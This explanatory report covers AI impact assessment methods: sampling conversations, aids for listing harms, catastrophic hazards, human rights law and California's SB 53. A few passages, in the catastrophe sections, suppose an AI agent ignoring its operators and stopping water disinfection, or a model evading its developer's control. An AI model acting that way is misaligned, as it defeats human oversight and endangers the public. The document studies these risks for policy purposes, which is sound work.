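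Software can enforce some restrictions. My AI refuses to write school essays, for example, and according to Kimmijser, a Microsoft filter helps prevent Copilot from judging employees on the basis of workplace communications. If the hospital's assistant had such a filter, a manager who asked which nurses seemed unmotivated should get no answer. But filters can also block or distort legitimate answers. Privacy Company wanted more information about Microsoft's filters and a way to adjust or disable them, and gave the lack of both as one reason for keeping two risks at medium.

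A strict ban may also lead employees to use AI without their employer's knowledge. Kimmijser warns of the security risks when employees bring their own AI tools to work. The point is fair, although Microsoft has an obvious interest in making it. A nurse who is not allowed to use the hospital's assistant for a handover note can still paste the note into a free chatbot on her phone, which the hospital's assessment does not cover.

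For the uses that remain, the assessor can describe typical cases and assess each one. Assessing every use this way would take too long. Berrick found that more companies now cover several comparable uses with one assessment, and Colorado's AI law similarly allows one assessment for "a comparable set" of systems. Neither the companies nor the law offers much guidance on when two uses are comparable.

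It makes more sense to group uses by who is affected and what happens if the output is wrong than by the type of task. Suppose that hospital staff use the assistant to summarise the staff newsletter, the notes for the next shift, and a complaint against a nurse. A mistake in the newsletter summary would hardly matter, but leaving an allergy out of the shift notes could kill a patient, and distorting the complaint could lead to the nurse losing her job. Summarising the complaint would therefore belong with writing job references, because an error in either could harm someone's employment.

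Assessors still choose typical cases based on their own idea of what is typical. Snap's restaurant question was a good case, but four successive DPIAs repeated it while teenagers were using the chatbot for other things. With an agent, even a well-chosen case may not predict the steps the agent will take (see "Assessing an AI agent before its tasks are known").

### Listing foreseeable misuse

Theft and fraud need a separate list because they would not appear among the typical uses of an office assistant. Microsoft's form included prompts for this, covering unsupported uses, sensitive uses, and deliberate or accidental misuse. For the hospital's assistant, the list might include an employee who looks for a neighbour's medical record, a manager who asks which nurses are likely to become pregnant, and an intruder who uses a stolen account to search for passwords. Each entry can be used to identify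 checks, such as a review of access rights. SLM Rijk told organisations to put these rights in order before introducing Copilot, because the assistant relies on existing permissions. If too many people can open a confidential folder, Copilot makes its contents much easier for them to find.

The AI Act treats misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, which is of limited help here. If the purpose is "helping staff with their work", the manager's question about pregnancy arguably falls within it. It is more useful for an assessor to ask which requests could harm someone, whether or not they fit the stated purpose.

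She should also ask the model's developer, which may know of possible uses and risks that it has not published. Many of the companies in Berrick's report had trouble getting such information. Some developers withheld it for commercial reasons, and sometimes their salespeople did not know it.

The main weakness of a list of misuses is that it doesn't show how often each one would happen. Someone might be tempted to look at the neighbour's medical record every week or once in ten years, and the assessor cannot work out which by reasoning alone. The list also has no natural end, so one with fifty entries may look thorough and still omit an important one.

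### What a sample of conversations can show

Records of real use can correct the assessor's guesses, and complaints are the easiest to collect. Privacy Company reports that SURF asks institutions using Copilot for copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. Complaints reveal problems that users notice and dislike, so the manager who got the answer he wanted about his nurses is unlikely to make one, and so are the nurses, who never saw the conversation.

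A random sample of conversations avoids this bias. Suppose the hospital allows its assistant only for letters and policies, but staff use it to rank job applicants in one conversation out of 200. An assessor who draws 1,000 conversations at random can expect about five to involve ranking, and the chance that she finds none is less than 1%. She would probably discover the forbidden use and learn roughly how common it is, so for uses of this frequency a sample is better evidence than anyone's list.

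Rare dangers are much harder to find this way. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are dangerous and *n* the number sampled. One random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the sample contains at least one dangerous conversation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. For a 95% chance, the assessor needs about 300,000 conversations. As a rule of thumb, if one conversation in N is dangerous, a 95% chance of finding one requires a sample of about 3N.

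| Share of conversations that are dangerous | Chance that a sample of 1,000 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Dangerous conversations among ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 | 10 |

The last column shows why a provider cannot ignore such rates. At ten million conversations a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means about 100 dangerous conversations a day, or roughly one every quarter of an hour. If the hospital's staff hold 2,000 conversations a day, the same rate means one dangerous conversation every fifty days, and the hospital could read samples for years without seeing one.

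A sample with no dangerous conversations can also be misleading. If an assessor reads 1,000 random conversations and finds nothing dangerous, she can conclude only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system that handles ten million conversations a day could still have nearly 30,000 dangerous ones daily.

Reading enough conversations by hand is hardly practical. At one minute each, 300,000 conversations would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. A provider can instead use software to search all conversations for suspicious ones. If a program caught every dangerous conversation and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, then out of ten million conversations a day it would flag the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Checking them at a minute each would take about 21 people working eight hours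 a day, which a large provider could afford.

This is a much better method than random reading, but someone must first decide which requests the program should treat as dangerous, so the search depends on the same list of misuses that it was supposed to correct. It can show how often a listed misuse occurs. It is less likely to find a misuse that nobody has thought of, or to detect a person who splits a dangerous request into ten innocent-looking questions. Random sampling may be most useful for finding unexpected but fairly common uses, which the assessor can then add to the search.

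Collecting the records also creates a privacy risk. Conversations with a hospital assistant may contain patients' names and illnesses, which the patients never meant an assessor to read. Even records without the text of conversations can pose a risk. Microsoft's 18-month storage period for such records, for example, received a medium risk rating. The hospital would have to decide how long it needs the records and who may read them, and its DPIA would have to cover the sampling too.

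The records also do not exist when a DPIA or FRIA is due, which is before the first use. A pilot can supply some data before the main launch, but usually not enough to reveal rare dangers. If 30 people, the number in the ICO's pilot, each held ten conversations a day for 60 working days, they would produce 18,000 conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing one during the pilot would be about one in six.

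The real chance is probably lower, because people who know that a project team is watching are less likely to misuse the product. When a single conversation could help someone cause a catastrophe, the assessor needs to know, before such a conversation appears in the records, whether the model could give that help. This requires the tests described in "Finding hazards from what a model can do".

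## Listing possible harms, and how many of them assessors foresee

Once the hospital's assessor has described how staff use the chat assistant and the ranking software, she has to list what could go wrong. Most assessors use an aid, such as a form, a list of harm types, a workshop, invented stories or a language model. Researchers have tested several of these aids, mostly by counting the harms people list when using them.

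### Five ways to produce a list

The simplest aid is a form with fixed questions. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of how to interest reluctant colleagues in responsible AI (RAI), reports that developers have many such forms to choose from. The questions influence which harms people list. In Johnson and Heidari's classroom study, students added harms that their form had named.

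Several of these studies use the same harm taxonomy, which sorts twenty types of harm under five headings that the assessor can go through in turn. She might write under "allocative harm" that a nurse loses an interview, and under "quality of service" that the assistant may work less well for staff who write in a second language. The other headings cover demeaning portrayals of groups, harm between individuals, and harm to society.

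In a workshop, a group of people, ideally including some the system would affect, lists possible harms. In one method, the Futures Wheel, the group writes a development in the middle of a sheet of paper and its consequences in a ring around it. The group then adds the consequences of those, up to three rings in all, and includes a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. For example, if all hospital staff use the assistant, new nurses may get little practice in writing handover notes, and may then leave out something important on a night when the assistant is not working.

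In scenario writing, each participant writes a short story instead. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of EU countries to write about 300 words on how AI that generates text or images might harm the news in five years. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot. The stories are meant to describe plausible futures, not to predict the real one.

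Language models can also suggest harms. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) developed an early example, AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"). It draws up a table with affected people in the rows and faulty behaviour of the system in the columns, and writes the beginning of a story for each cell. The 16 columns cover every combination of four choices: whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, whether it happens once or repeatedly, whether the story describes it as severe, and whether the story names a type of harm. For example, a story might begin with you as a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and break off at "you may be harmed because". Paid online workers and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, then completed the sentence.

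Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe a program, RiskLens, that starts from harms that have already happened. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents and shows the five that seem most relevant. A language model then explains how something similar might happen with the new product. To make the comparison, RiskLens assigns each product exactly one of 32 fields of application, which suits the ranking software better than an assistant that staff use for anything.

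### Longer lists

*Farsight* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that an aid can lengthen a list of harms. It describes a program of the same name for people who write prompts for language models. The program suggests uses of the product, then people each use affects, then harms to those people. In the experiment, 42 people at Google first spent up to ten minutes listing harms of an e-mail summariser without help. They then worked on a filter for toxic text with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined a Microsoft procedure with the taxonomy of twenty harms. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, again without help.

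On average, those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The number hardly changed for users of the written guide. The participants evidently learned something from the two programs that they could apply without them. In another comparison, 28 of the participants used a program for one product and the guide for another, and listed about four more harms with the program. The language model generated some of those extra harms, and the participant only had to agree with them and consider them worth reporting to colleagues.

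The gains were smaller when people worked in teams. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams had an AI tool that offered hints, sorted ideas and looked up real incidents, and others had no tool. For a companion chatbot, the teams with the tool listed 96 risks and the others listed 80. For a system that helps allocate donor kidneys, the totals were 46 and 42. Each side had only about three teams for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference.

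Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the tool. Teams mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant reported being less critical of its suggestions when in a hurry. Govers and colleagues conclude that such tools should support a team's work and leave most of the thinking to people.

Long lists also take time to read. AHA! produced 4,113 harms for five uses of AI, or more than 800 per use on average. At one minute per harm, an assessor would need almost 14 hours to review the list for a single use. Buçinca and colleagues classed only 7% of the answers as meaningless or as describing no real harm, so discarding those would save little time. All nine specialists in responsible AI whom they interviewed found sensible harms on the lists that they thought they would have missed. Some said the tool replaced the work of thinking up harms with the demanding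 work of reviewing them.

### More varied lists

A long list of harms is of limited use if most of them are of the same type. To measure variety, Buçinca and colleagues sorted the answers into more than fifty types and counted how many each source named per group of affected people. In the hiring case, the online workers named 11.1 types on average and GPT-3 named 10.9. Together they named 13.6. For software that reports toxic e-mails to a manager, the workers named 13.7, GPT-3 named 14.1, and together they named 19.2.

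The combined lists held about twice as many answers, so asking twice as many workers would probably have produced some of this gain. But the two sources tended to name different harms. The workers wrote more about legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities. The difference was statistically clear in four of the five cases and marginal in the fifth, hiring.

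The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many harms both sources missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. In the hiring case, 11.1 + 10.9 − 13.6 = 8.4 types were on both lists, so the workers had found 77% of GPT-3's 10.9 types. If they found the same share of all types, there are 11.1 ÷ 0.77, or about 14.4, in all, and the two sources together missed fewer than one.

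This result is too optimistic to rely on, because the calculation assumes that GPT-3 is no more likely to miss a harm the workers missed than any other harm. But GPT-3 learned from text that people wrote, and it completed the same sentences as the workers. A harm that is unfamiliar to one is probably unfamiliar to the other, so the true number of missed types is likely to be higher.

Asking people with different occupations may help assessors foresee more harms, because their experiences differ. Kieslich and colleagues analysed 119 stories by 35 news consumers, 41 people with experience in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 information technology workers. All three groups wrote about job losses, factual errors and sensational reporting. Only the consumers mentioned mental harm, only the writers mentioned the blurring of journalism and advertising, and only the technology workers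 mentioned freedom of expression. Copyright appeared only in the consumers' stories, although the writers had more reason to worry about it. A theme could come from very few stories, so a second sample might divide the themes differently among the groups.

Language models also miss some harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, collected 37,689 pairs of AI systems and negative effects from English-language news articles published in 30 countries. They sorted the effects into ten categories and found that the harms GPT-4 generated from system descriptions left gaps in some categories. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, covered a wider range after further training on the news data. It had an advantage because the same data was used both to train it and to measure coverage.

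In the workshops, teams' ideas were no more original with the AI tool. Raters gave the chatbot risks an average novelty score of 1.83 out of 3 with the tool and 1.80 without it. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the tool's suggestions were mainly about the model's capabilities, while people thought more about society and the long term. A team that replaces its own discussion with such a tool might therefore lose some of its most useful ideas.

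The wording of a prompt has a large effect. When AHA!'s prompt was changed from "you may be harmed because" to "you may experience financial strain because", a larger share of the answers were about lost money and opportunities. An assessor can use this to explore a harm she already suspects. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) does this deliberately, giving a language model a type of harm and asking for a story about it set in the United States in 2029. In a successor, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a model rewrites such stories to include a policy, such as a requirement that publishers provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. This could help assessors compare remedies, but only for harms that someone has already named.

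### Harms that later occurred

An assessor needs to know how many of the harms that later happen were on her list. Suppose the hospital's assessor lists 40 kinds of harm, and ten kinds occur in the next two years, seven of which were on her list. She foresaw 70% of the kinds of harm that occurred. The hospital may have prevented some of the other 33 after reading the list, so those entries are not necessarily mistakes. Prevention can also lower her percentage, because the harms that still occur will tend to be ones she did not expect.

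No published experiment appears to have measured this share. Researchers have instead asked people or language models to judge the lists. For *Farsight*, seven researchers, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated how likely and how severe the harms were. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the aids. But the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

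The raters who judged the workshop teams' lists agreed much more closely. They rated the chatbot risks as more probable when teams had the AI tool (4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.40 without it). This is encouraging, but people may find a harm probable because they have heard of it before. If so, raters would give a lower score to an unusual prediction that later came true.

Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tried it on products from the next twenty months. A language model rated its choice of incidents above a simpler program's in 85.3% of comparisons. This shows that its choices still looked relevant for newer products, but not that those products went on to cause such harms. The data might allow a real test of foresight, because they also include 1,688 incidents added for the later period. A researcher could check how many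 of these resemble harms that RiskLens would have suggested beforehand for comparable products.

Some studies come closer by comparing what people wrote about risks with records of what happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the same labels, including who was harmed and the type of harm, to passages from company disclosures and to 1,901 AI incidents, so readers can see which recorded harms companies mention. A match does not prove that a company foresaw the harm, because the labelled passages cover harms AI has already caused as well as those it could cause.

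Experts in the software security community OWASP compiled a list of the ten main security risks in applications of large language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked the list against databases of software flaws and AI incidents. More than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside its scope. They included facial recognition that identified the wrong person, hiring tools that discriminated and recommendation software that radicalised users. The experts had not tried to predict these harms, since their list covers only weaknesses in language models. But a hospital that relied on the list would not consider whether a hiring tool might discriminate against a nurse with a foreign diploma. The analysis also has a label for "weaponized LLM abuse", marked as new, which suggests that the ten original entries did not adequately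 cover people who use a language model as a weapon.

News reports are a less reliable record of events than they seem. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which also collects negative effects from the press, defines them to include harms that "have or may affect" people, so it covers journalists' fears along with actual events. The press also seldom reports on people who gradually stop making their own decisions, and Allaham and colleagues found that their news data lacked alienation and loss of agency, which researchers had described elsewhere.

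Incident databases have a similar weakness. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias and quotes one database, AIAAIC, which defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". A nurse whose application the software ranks fiftieth will probably never learn why, so nobody reports it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats its estimates of harm, drawn from a database of 1,405 incidents, as lower bounds. Assessors can use these records to find harms they missed, but not to confirm that their lists are complete, because the records omit unreported harms and catastrophes that have not yet happened.

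### Why the lists favour familiar harms

Assessors who start from a use tend to list bias, privacy violations and errors, partly because their forms include questions about these harms and researchers have developed many ways to measure them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. An assessor can choose from hundreds of measures to check whether the ranking software treats two groups equally, but will find very few for its effect on applicants' dignity.

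Rismani and colleagues also found that researchers usually considered only a few hazards for each type of harm, and that most measures examined a model or its output on its own. In the hospital, a fair-looking score can still do damage because the officer reads only thirty applications. (Their search was limited to papers on eleven ethical principles, so it says little about how often researchers test models for dangerous abilities.)

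Past cases also shape which harms are listed. The hiring, lending and medical examples in AHA! came from real incidents, and both Farsight and RiskLens show their users reports of earlier harm. These cases make the risks concrete, but even the most similar one on record may not closely match the use being assessed. In an invented example in *Farsight*, a teacher designs a program to comment on her pupils' essays and receives articles that are mainly about pupils who use AI to cheat.

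Some researchers prefer documented harms on principle. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, derived 14 categories of risk and harm from 167 papers, many of them about bias and discrimination. They argue that governments have focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on people whom AI already harms, especially marginalized people. This is a good reason to list present harms, but a weaker reason to leave out a severe harm that has not yet happened, since the lack of past cases may only mean that the ability to cause it is new.

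Finally, assessors do not know what the model can do in areas that no one has tested. Before using an aid, most participants in the Google experiment started from technical failures they already knew about, such as wrong summaries and invented facts. Afterwards, more of them started from the people who would use the product. This is an improvement for the hospital, because it directs attention to the nurse as well as the software. But a personnel officer who thinks carefully about nurses will still not discover that the underlying model can help someone break into a power station's computers. A language model used to suggest harms can repeat published warnings about such attacks, but it has no information about another model's untested abilities either.

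### What wider participation and better prompts can repair

Defenders of use-specific assessment can reply that these faults lie in how people carry it out. An assessor can add questions if the form is too narrow and invite other people if the participants are too alike. The evidence supports this for harms that someone can recognise from experience. A nurse who trained abroad will probably mention unfamiliar diplomas unprompted. A patient may point out that the hospital could end up with weaker nurses. A few teenagers could have told Snap that people their age would ask a chatbot about more than restaurants.

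Better prompts can also draw assessors' attention to people who never use the system. After using Farsight, more participants considered such people, and more considered how one harm can lead to another. Assessors can get some of this benefit without special software by asking, for each use, who else it affects and what would happen next.

Participants can contribute only the experiences they have. Of the 119 people whose stories Kieslich and colleagues analysed, 106 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. Recruiting through an online panel for £11 is a cheap way to hear from many people, but it reaches few of the people a hospital might overlook. Workshops with people from a particular group take more effort, and the hospital has to know which group to invite.

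The reply is less certain for harms that build up over many decisions. Participants in the chatbot and kidney workshops did think about society and the long term. But AHA! obtained much the same kinds of harm whether its text described a single error or repeated ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two versions may have been too similar. In one case, the only difference was "a post" versus "posts". A clearer prompt might work, but a job applicant in a workshop still cannot know how many other employers use the same model.

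The reply is weakest for dangers that come from a model's untested abilities. The assessor could add a question to her form about whether the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon. Going by the AHA! results, this would put weapons on the list. But nurses, patients and personnel officers could only guess at the answer, however many of them were invited. Someone has to test the model to find out (see "Finding hazards from what a model can do"). Somebody also has to think of the question first, which is harder when the model's own developers do not expect the ability.

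## Naming who is affected when the hazard is a catastrophe

Suppose the hospital's assessor has added biological weapons to her list of possible harms. She then has to fill in point (c), the people affected, and point (d), the risks of harm to them. Both points fit the case of the nurse with the foreign diploma, but they are much harder to fill in for a disease that someone creates with a model's help, a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity, or an AI system that escapes human control.

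### Five difficulties with people and rights as units

If someone released an infectious disease, anyone could catch it, so the assessor would probably write "the public" under point (c), which gives her nothing to check. She could be more specific if she knew more about the disease, since a lung infection would probably kill mostly old people, and contaminated food would harm whoever ate it. But she would then be using the hazard to identify the people, which reverses the order of the form. She would also need to know already what the model could help someone make.

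In a cyberattack, the model harms people through a criminal who uses it. An intruder might use a model to write the code that shuts down a power company, and a patient at home might die when her breathing machine stops. No deployer chose this use, so it does not appear in any deployer's description of its own process. It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed. Suppose 100 people attempt such an attack in a year, and two would succeed without the model but three succeed with it. The model has caused one extra successful attack, but it may be impossible to tell which of the three it was. In practice, the assessor would also not know how many people try.

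Rights are also a poor measure of a catastrophe's size. An AI agent running a waterworks might ignore its operators and stop disinfecting the water, killing ten people. If the same agent ran waterworks across a continent, the same failure might kill ten million. An assessor using a form with one row for each right would record an infringement of the right to life in both cases and give both the highest rating. This is because each person who dies loses the right entirely, and the row has no place for the number of deaths.

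Ordinary assessments have good reason not to add people up, because the hospital should not be able to justify treating one nurse unfairly by pointing to the time it saves for 400 other applicants. But this principle does not help anyone decide which of two disasters to prevent first. Article 27 leaves some room for counting. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that point (d) concerns risks of harm, so the assessment covers fundamental rights only indirectly. A deployer could therefore treat the number of deaths as part of the severity of the harm, although none of the six points requires this.

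Consulting affected people is also difficult, because no chatbot has yet helped to start an epidemic and so there are no survivors of one to consult. Survivors of natural epidemics can describe overcrowded wards and families who could not visit the dying, but not how someone might use a model to obtain a dangerous virus, which is what the assessor most needs to know. Human extinction would leave no survivors at all, so assessors could not learn from a first case.

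Finally, the organisation that fills in the form may have no connection with the harm. The hospital uses a model to rank applications, while someone on another continent uses the same model, through another company's product, to design a poison. The hospital cannot see this, and cancelling its own contract would not prevent it. The developer could do much more, but Article 27 places the duty on deployers. The Article also leaves out many of the business arrangements through which models spread. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), it does not require a fundamental rights assessment for every cloud contract or model partnership.

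### What human rights law can answer

A FRIA is only one application of human rights, and human rights law as a whole has more to offer on catastrophic hazards. UN officials regard such hazards as their concern. In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

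The most useful text is the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 *General comment No. 36*, which interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. States that have joined the treaty must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including those from criminals, terrorists and companies. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee also expects states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups and, when necessary, to plan for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services".

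This largely answers the difficulty about crime, because a state cannot excuse its own inaction by blaming the murderer. It also helps when nobody can name the victims, since the duty covers general dangers such as industrial accidents and widespread disease. The Committee is stricter about deportation, where the risk must be personal to the individual, and general conditions in the country are not enough except in the most extreme cases. But that rule concerns whether a state may send a particular person somewhere, and does not limit the duty to protect a whole population.

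The duty covers only reasonably foreseeable threats and requires only measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden. It therefore applies most clearly after someone has found the threat. If no one has tested whether a model can help make a weapon, a government can argue that it could not have foreseen the danger, though this argument becomes weaker as more experts warn of the danger.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must regulate AI even while experts disagree about the danger. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which says that states should not postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage because they lack full scientific certainty. In their view, such a threat is established if many leading AI experts are worried. They compare the situation to the climate negotiations of 1991,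 when a representative of small island states said they feared that the proof others were waiting for would kill them.

The legal status of precaution is one weak point in the argument. Druzin and colleagues find strong support for treating it as a general principle of international law, but they cite a World Trade Organization panel which noted in 2006 that no international court had settled the question. Other critics object that strict precaution ignores the benefits of the technology it delays. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar on whom these critics rely, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. This reply seems fair for extinction but less convincing for smaller disasters, where the lost benefits might include new medicines that would have saved many lives. Even if the whole argument succeeds,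 a state would be obliged to act but would have no guidance from it on whether pathogens or power stations deserve more attention.

Human rights law also binds states, not companies, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights include a responsibility for companies to avoid harming people, but they are not legally binding. The right to life therefore does not by itself require a developer to assess its model. A state would first have to pass a law that gives this duty to the developer instead of the hospital.

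The Guiding Principles are more helpful on the size of a disaster. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, explain that an assessor should consider scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it may affect) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). They add likelihood, as many practitioners do. The two waterworks disasters are equally grave and equally irreversible, but one has a scope of ten people and the other ten million. A rights-based assessment can therefore distinguish between them if the assessor records the number of people affected as well as the right at stake.

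Raman and colleagues do not give a formula for combining these factors, so an assessor comparing ten deaths with 100,000 unfair rejections must use her own judgement.

Raman and colleagues' method for testing models also depends on a known use. In their case study, five language models wrote about Donald Trump's false claim in a 2024 presidential debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The people affected, news readers and the Haitian community, were easy to name. To measure scope, they suggest checking whether a model performs worse for some groups than for others, which would be of little use for an epidemic. They do not measure remediability, because it depends on who uses the model. For example, an editor may catch a false statement before it is published. This is less of a problem for catastrophes, because deaths cannot be reversed, whoever used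 the model.

Human rights law can also take account of people who do not exist yet. The UN Human Rights Committee recognises that climate change and environmental damage threaten the right to life of "present and future generations". Nobody can name future people either, so protecting them cannot depend on a list of names. However, the Committee was writing about the environment, and a government could dispute the analogy to AI.

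Another proposal avoids naming the people affected. In 2023 Bajgar and Horenovsky suggested that every AI system should respect a minimal set of negative human rights, rights that others must not violate, such as the right to life. This rule applies to a model without a fixed purpose as easily as to a recruitment tool. But it is a standard for how systems should behave, so an assessor would still have to find out whether a model meets it.

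These replies help least with consultation. The assessor can partly make up for being unable to consult the victims by asking people who each know one part of the chain of events. A virologist can judge which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, a power engineer can say how long a region would be without electricity, and a home-care nurse knows which patients would run out of oxygen first. None of them has experienced the whole disaster, so somebody else has to connect their answers.

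### Units that count magnitude

Some documents start from the size of the harm instead of the people affected. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, advises developers to set priorities by the magnitude of possible impacts as well as their likelihood, and to track important risks that nobody can measure yet. Tracking such risks is sensible for catastrophes, because an assessor who omitted every hazard without a reliable probability would omit most catastrophes.

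For rating magnitude, the Berkeley profile refers to a five-level scale in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). The scale closely follows a table in US government guidance on risks to information systems. An impact is "moderate" if, for example, it significantly harms individuals without killing anyone or causing life-threatening injuries. It is "high" if it has a severe or catastrophic effect, which can include loss of life, and "very high" if it has several such effects.

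None of the levels specifies a number of deaths. A single death could count as "high", while ten deaths and ten million deaths could both count as "very high", so the top of the scale distinguishes death tolls little better than the row for the right to life did. But *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* also lets organisations use numerical estimates and set their own thresholds between levels. A developer could start a new level at every hundredfold increase in deaths.

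The Berkeley profile adds a list of factors that can lead to severe or catastrophic harm. These factors include misuse for weapons, simultaneous failures in critical infrastructure, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and bias that affects large numbers of people in the same way. According to Barrett and colleagues, the impact would typically be greater when more of them are present. They provide no scoring system, although they say a later version may include one.

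Counting the factors would be a poor substitute for estimating the number of victims. Suppose one model can help someone make a biological weapon but has no other factor on the list. Another spreads false news, treats many job applicants unfairly and puts many people out of work. The second model has three factors and the first has only one, but the first might lead to far more deaths. The list is more useful as a set of questions for the developer, who can then estimate the number of victims for each "yes".

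California has written such a number into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

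- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 is a political choice. Some threshold is necessary, but 49 deaths are not a different kind of event from 51. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

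SB 53 avoids several of the difficulties that a FRIA has with catastrophes. Nobody has to name the victims, because the law considers their number rather than their identity. The developer does the assessment, and a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These assessments cover dangers that arise before a model has any deployer, which a FRIA cannot cover.

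The words "materially contribute" can cover harm that a criminal commits with a model's help. If a terrorist makes a weapon with a model's expert help, the model may have contributed materially even though the terrorist chose to use the weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's RAISE Act, as proposed at the time, instead required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under that wording, a developer could more easily argue that the harm was improbable, because hardly any of its users are terrorists.

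The Californian definition also has gaps. Suppose an intruder uses a model to attack a waterworks, directing it step by step, and a thousand people die. The definition's wording seems to exclude this attack because a human supervised the model, the model did not escape anyone's control, and the intruder used none of the listed weapons. The definition would cover the same attack if the model had carried it out unsupervised. The distinction makes sense in a law about what models do by themselves, but the attack harms the same people in both cases.

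The definition also leaves unclear how probable a risk must be to count as "material". A developer that estimates the chance of a deadly epidemic at one in 10,000 a year could argue that the risk is material or that it isn't. The threshold also separates ten deaths from 60 but puts 60 and ten million in the same category.

The three measures give quite different results for the same events:

| Event | Severity under the UN Guiding Principles | Impact scale of 2022 | SB 53 |
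|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people die in one incident | Grave and irreversible; ten people affected | At least "high" | Too few deaths |
| Ten million people die in one incident | Grave and irreversible; ten million people affected | Presumably "very high" | Covered if the model acted in one of the three listed ways |
| Bias costs 100,000 applicants an interview | Less grave and partly reversible; 100,000 people affected | Possibly "high", since widespread bias is a listed factor | Not covered |

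### A catastrophe on a five-by-five grid

After rating the severity of each hazard, an assessor has to combine that rating with the hazard's likelihood. Many assessors use a grid, rating severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. This works tolerably well for common harms of similar size, but it can seriously misrank catastrophes.

The first of three invented hazards is a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. It has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would kill ten million people. The second is an accident that has the same yearly chance but would kill ten people. The third is a mistake by the hospital's assistant that happens about once a year and keeps 20 patients in bed for an extra week, but kills nobody. On this grid, a likelihood of 1 means very rare and a 4 means roughly once a year, while a severity of 3 means serious but temporary harm and a 5 means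 that people die.

The expected toll is the yearly chance multiplied by the number of deaths. For the pandemic it is 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. This is an average over a very long time, and in nearly every year nobody would die from it.

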